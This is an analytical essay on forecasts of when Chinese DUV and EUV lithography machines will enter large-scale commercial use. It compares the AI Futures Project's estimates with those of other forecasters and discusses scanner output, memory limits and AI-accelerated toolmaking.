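### The June 2026 forecast

Low, Turner and Dean wrote the forecast for the AI Futures Project. They tried to date two events:

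- Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production enter large-scale commercial use.
- Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm production or better enter large-scale commercial use.

They used two methods. The industry-level method measures how long the world's leading companies took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the year China started. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine, and adds the time ASML needed from there. The arithmetic is the same in both:

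forecast year = China's starting year + (year the leaders succeeded − leaders' starting year)

Each method gives an early and a late date, depending on the starting and finishing points.

| Event and method | Leaders' history | China's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry-level, early | Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
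| 7 nm DUV, industry-level, late | ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production: 27 years | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product-level, early | ASML's level in 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV, product-level, late | ASML's level in 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production: 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
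| 5 nm EUV, industry-level, early | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | The "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry-level, late | The same 23 years | Huawei's push into chip equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product-level, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 5 nm production: 12 years | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV, product-level, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 5 nm production: 14 years | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

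Both methods centre on about 2035 for DUV, while their midpoints for EUV are 2041 and 2038. Low, Turner and Dean treat each midpoint as a median, but it is only the average of two dates, and they attach no probability to the ranges. They present the dates as base rates, or starting points to be adjusted for differences between China's position and ASML's. They discuss those differences at length but do not publish an adjusted date. Tom's Hardware left out this caveat and reported "between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035" as the forecast itself.

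### How much rests on ASML's history

We can test the industry-level method on machines that China has already tried to build. ASML shipped its first commercial dry 193 nm scanner in 1998, ten years after Nikon's research machine. Adding ten years to SMEE's founding gives a forecast of 2012. SMEE had a prototype by then but has sold few if any since.

The method predicts China's first immersion scanner more accurately if the count starts later. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 16 years after Nikon's research machine and 13 years after its own first KrF scanner. Counting 16 years from SMEE's founding predicts a Chinese immersion scanner in 2018, while counting 13 years from SMEE's KrF scanner predicts 2024. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's machine in 2025, so the first prediction was seven years too early and the second was one year too early. For 7 nm, the first starting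 point gives 2032 and the second gives 2038. The immersion result favours the later date, but only weakly, because Chinese fabs had little interest in domestic scanners for most of that period and now have much more.

The product-level method depends on how advanced Chinese machines are today, which nobody outside the programme has measured. If Yuliangsheng's prototype is closer to the NXT:1950i of 2009, as press reports suggested, than to ASML's machines of 2007, the range becomes earlier, at 2031–2034. The Swiss bank UBS puts China's lithography level with ASML's in 2004, which would make the range later, at 2036–2039.

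ASML's pace also depended on its customers. Between 2007 and 2018, chipmakers worked through several nodes before reaching 7 nm, and each node needed new transistors, materials and designs as well as better scanners. TSMC could not have started 7 nm production in 2010 even with a perfect immersion scanner. SMIC already has a 7 nm process, so it could use a good enough domestic scanner almost at once. China may therefore not have to repeat the part of those eleven years that ASML spent waiting for the rest of the industry.

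Basing the forecast only on ASML creates a bias in the other direction, because ASML succeeded. Nikon and Canon also tried to build EUV machines and gave up, and the method leaves out the possibility of failure. This matters less for immersion DUV, where Nikon also succeeded. For EUV, a range of 2037 to 2044 is best read as conditional on the programme working.

### What the July production news changes

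A month after the forecast, reports appeared that Aishengna had started building immersion scanners. These reports concern a different event from the one forecast, though some people saw them as a refutation. DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna's first machines are going to fabs for validation at 28 nm, and nobody has shown that they can print the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) wrote that "the timing is what stings", but its headline misstates the forecast, which gives 2032 as the earliest date for DUV and the mid-2030s as the middle of the range.

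Low, Turner and Dean had already expected Yuliangsheng to have a production model, roughly equal to the NXT:1950i, in 2027. ASML took six to nine years to get from that machine to 7 nm, depending on the endpoint, so counting from 2027 gives 2033–2036, the same as the product-level range. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as the 1950i, the range moves to 2032–2035. The news therefore brings the forecast forward by about a year at most, and not at all if the first machines turn out to be further test models. The three forecasters had not edited their post by 11 November 2026.

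Stronger evidence would have to come from a fab. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine, with published throughput and yield, and for delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027. Both would show that the programme is on schedule at 28 nm. To bring the 7 nm date into the 2020s, SMIC would also have to qualify the machine for finely patterned layers, where overlay matters most. If it did so in 2028, China would have made in two years the progress that took ASML at least six.

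### What other forecasters are predicting

Several company executives have given dates or estimates of China's lag. The AI Futures Project quotes a March 2026 prediction by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's chief executive made his own prediction in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. TrendForce reported the UBS estimates the same month. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports the view of Ahn Jin-ho, the Korean EUV specialist who doubted Langdao's announcement.

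Crowds of volunteers have also made forecasts. In late 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American research institute RAND, asked volunteers about immersion scanners in *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and about EUV in *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had similar questions open in September 2025.

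| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Immersion DUV** | | |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028–2031 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A machine for volume manufacturing that exposes 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
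| Metaculus | A Chinese machine used in volume production anywhere | 80% before 2028 |
| **EUV** | | |
| AI Futures Project | 5 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial use | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | Domestic EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn | EUV for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Patel | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A machine for volume manufacturing that exposes 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
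| Metaculus | A Chinese fab's volume process that uses EUV | 90% before 2033 |
| Huang | "Advanced" lithography machines | By 2030 |

Much of the disagreement about DUV is only apparent, and the UBS, Patel and June forecasts could all be right. UBS does not address 7 nm, and its dates fit a company that builds many 28 nm scanners by 2030 and reaches 7 nm several years later. Patel's prediction includes a strict requirement for where the parts come from but no standard for speed or overlay.

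Patel's EUV prediction is very easy to meet. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The Shenzhen prototype arguably counts already. Huang's term "advanced" is even vaguer, and he has a commercial reason to argue that export controls will not hold China back for long.

The RAND and Metaculus crowds do disagree with the specialists about EUV. By the throughput formula used earlier for Langdao's source, a scanner needs about 125 W of light entering it to process 90 wafers an hour, even if the rest of the machine works as well as ASML's did in 2017. Langdao reports 15 W. A Chinese team would have about three years to raise that power, sustain it and build a production scanner around the source, which makes nearly even odds look too high. The 90% on Metaculus is partly due to the question's wording, which covers a Chinese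 fab using any EUV machine, including a foreign one. The site's median date for China to "manufacture" EUV equipment was June 2027, but a single working prototype might satisfy that question.

RAND later compared its crowd with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who forecast, discuss their reasons and revise. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) summarises RAND's finding that the panel was slightly more accurate. This finding can only cover the immersion question, because the EUV deadline is still three years away. The answer was almost certainly no, since the first production immersion machines seem to date from mid-2026. One answered question cannot show which method is better, and the crowd's forecasts were not scored, so its members had less reason to take care.

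ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it has no EUV machines, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). The article's headline presents this as 10 to 15 years of catching up, but the size of the lag doesn't show when China will close it. The lag could stay the same indefinitely, and Fouquet gave the same figure in 2024. The figure also fits machines better than chips, because SMIC was selling 7 nm chips only four years after TSMC started making them. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, puts the lag in EUV at about 15 years. Both men know the machines unusually well, but they also have an incentive to reassure investors.

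Chinese experts are more cautious than Huang. In February 2026 nine senior figures in the country's chip industry, including a co-founder of SMIC, published proposals in the journal *Science & Technology Review*, according to a post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, an online forum discussion. They suggested that by 2030 China should have secure 28 nm production, stable 14 nm production and a fully domestic 7 nm line in trial operation. The AI Futures Project infers from this that large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s, near the start of its own forecast range.

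Those are targets, and China has missed similar ones. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for domestic companies to make half of China's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. SMEE's poor sales show that China missed the 90 nm goal. Immersion production began at least a year and a half late, even if a handful of machines built for validation count as production. A similar delay to the 2030 proposals would put the trial line in about 2032 and large-scale production some years later.

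### What 25 domestic scanners would add

Aishengna reportedly plans to build five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It has not published their speed, so the table uses three assumed values. "Throughput" here accounts for time lost to breakdowns.

| | 30% of ASML's throughput | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of ASML machines | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Compared with China's 343 imported immersion scanners | 2.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
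| Compared with the 130 ASML expects to ship in 2026 | 5.8% | 9.6% | 15% |

China added far more machines in a single year by importing them. AEI estimates that Chinese buyers bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 90.

Imports have since fallen to perhaps 26 machines a year, and the MATCH Act could end them in late 2027. If Aishengna's scanners ran at half the speed of ASML's, it would need to build 52 a year to replace those imports. It would pass that level in 2029 if it doubled its output every year after 2027, or in 2030 if output grew by 50% a year. It would never reach it if parts shortages held output at 20 a year. Losing ASML's servicing would be harder to make up for. If a tenth of the imported machines then wore out every year, replacing them would take another 69 domestic scanners a year. The total of about 120 would be close to ASML's current output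 for the whole world.

Twenty-five scanners would matter more for AI chips than these percentages suggest. In the middle case worked out earlier, one ASML scanner can print about 3,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, so the equivalent of 12.5 ASML machines could print about 37,500. That is nearly twice what Nikkei's sources said China was making in early 2026. SMIC could use the domestic machines on its 28 nm lines, freeing 7 nm-capable ASML machines there to print these wafers. This could begin soon after Aishengna's scanners qualify at 28 nm, years before the event that Low, Turner and Dean are trying to date.

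Even so, the extra wafers would do little for China's computing power at first, because memory is scarcer. A year's output at 37,500 wafers a month would contain about 29 million good dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. Packaging them with high-bandwidth memory would take about 58 million stacks, more than ten times what Huawei can expect from Chinese suppliers in 2027. SMIC would also need many more etching and deposition machines.

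A shortage of scanners would limit production if China pursued its largest reported target, another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. That would occupy about 167 ASML scanners, or 333 domestic ones running at half the speed. China could not take that many from its imported fleet without giving up much of its memory and ordinary chip production. Domestic immersion machines would therefore affect the computing comparison most if memory output grows quickly in the next few years, or if the imported fleet begins to fail.

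More immersion scanners would let China make more of its current chips, while EUV machines would make each chip more powerful by printing transistors more densely.

### What could bring the dates forward

Chinese engineers know which designs worked for ASML, and they can learn more from people who built the machines. In a 2021 CSET survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven industry experts rated skilled staff about as important to Chinese toolmaking as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. There is a precedent at SMIC, whose co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung with a group of engineers and turned the company into a serious competitor. But Liang's team could buy its machines from the same suppliers as TSMC, while engineers who leave ASML for China cannot order lenses from Zeiss.

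Espionage has the same limitation. Hackers from China have broken into ASML's network more than once, and a former employee took trade secrets from the company, though ASML said the theft was probably not material to its business. Stolen files could include drawings, software and test procedures that save years of trial and error. They are less useful for work such as polishing mirrors, which relies heavily on skills people learn by doing it.

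A Chinese maker of EUV machines would also have a bigger market than ASML did at first. ASML's first EUV customers needed tens of machines a year, mostly for smartphone chips. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 a year because of AI. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on chipmaking equipment in China will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. Chinese suppliers of lasers or lenses can therefore invest with more confidence than ASML's suppliers could in the 2000s.

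### How AI could speed up toolmaking

AI is the factor most likely to make ASML's history a poor guide. AI systems could write a scanner's software, simulate experiments and search a fab's measurements for the cause of a fault. Automated laboratories could run more experiments, and robots could help build the machines. The AI Futures Project discusses all of these but leaves them out of its ranges because it does not know how large the effect would be.

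A simple formula shows what the effect depends on:

years with AI = years without AI × (physical share + (1 − physical share) / speed-up)

The physical share is the part of the work that AI cannot speed up, such as growing crystals, polishing lenses or running a scanner for months to see what wears out. The table applies the formula to 2036, the late product-level date for 7 nm DUV, and assumes that AI has no effect before 2027.

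| Physical share of the work | AI doubles the speed of the rest | AI makes the rest ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2035 | 2034 |
| 60% | 2034 | 2033 |
| 30% | 2033 | 2030 |

Very capable AI brings the date forward by only two years if most of the work is physical, and by six if most of it is not. Nobody has measured how much of the work on lithography is physical. ASML's experience with EUV suggests that the share is high late in development, when engineers run the machines in fabs and fix what fails. But the share can shrink, for example if a good simulation makes half the test runs unnecessary.

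AI may help DUV sooner than EUV. A 7 nm immersion scanner differs from a 28 nm one mostly in overlay, and software can correct part of the overlay error by adjusting the exposure to match each wafer's measured distortion. Chinese engineers could reduce that error with better code and more data from SMIC, but software cannot make up for insufficient power in an EUV light source.

Access to good AI should not be a serious obstacle for China's lithography programme, since Chinese models trail American ones by months and the programme will take years. Running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of computing power, but the state could give a priority project what it needs. ASML can use the same methods, so AI would bring forward Chinese 7 nm or EUV production more than it would narrow the gap with ASML.

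### What could push the dates back

TrendForce (2025) notes that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum system for EUV each took around ten years to approach the standard for volume manufacturing. China can work on all four at once, but a scanner will not be ready until the slowest of them is. If each had a 70% chance of being ready by 2037, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 24% chance of all four being ready by then. The true figure would be higher because the chances are linked, with the same money and state support behind each part.

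Fabs could also slow the development of domestic scanners by avoiding them for as long as they can use ASML's. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML stands to lose sales under the act, but he is probably right that it would increase demand for domestic machines. The act could still delay those machines if it cut off the supply of their Japanese parts.

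SMIC is a less experienced partner than the ones ASML had. It is also much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025, so it has fewer wafers to spare for tests. When yields are already low, its engineers will also find it harder to tell whether the scanner caused a bad wafer.

ASML's progress reduces how much China's machines would change the comparison, though it does not delay them. The DUV machines that ASML may still sell to China use a platform from 2015, and Fouquet says the company has been through eight generations since. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML intends to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. Together, the two increases would take capacity from 130 machines a year to about 220. ASML also expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. If it held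 the 2027 rate, it would add about 800 more after 2027 and by the end of 2037, the earliest year in which China would be using its own EUV machines at scale under Low, Turner and Dean's method.
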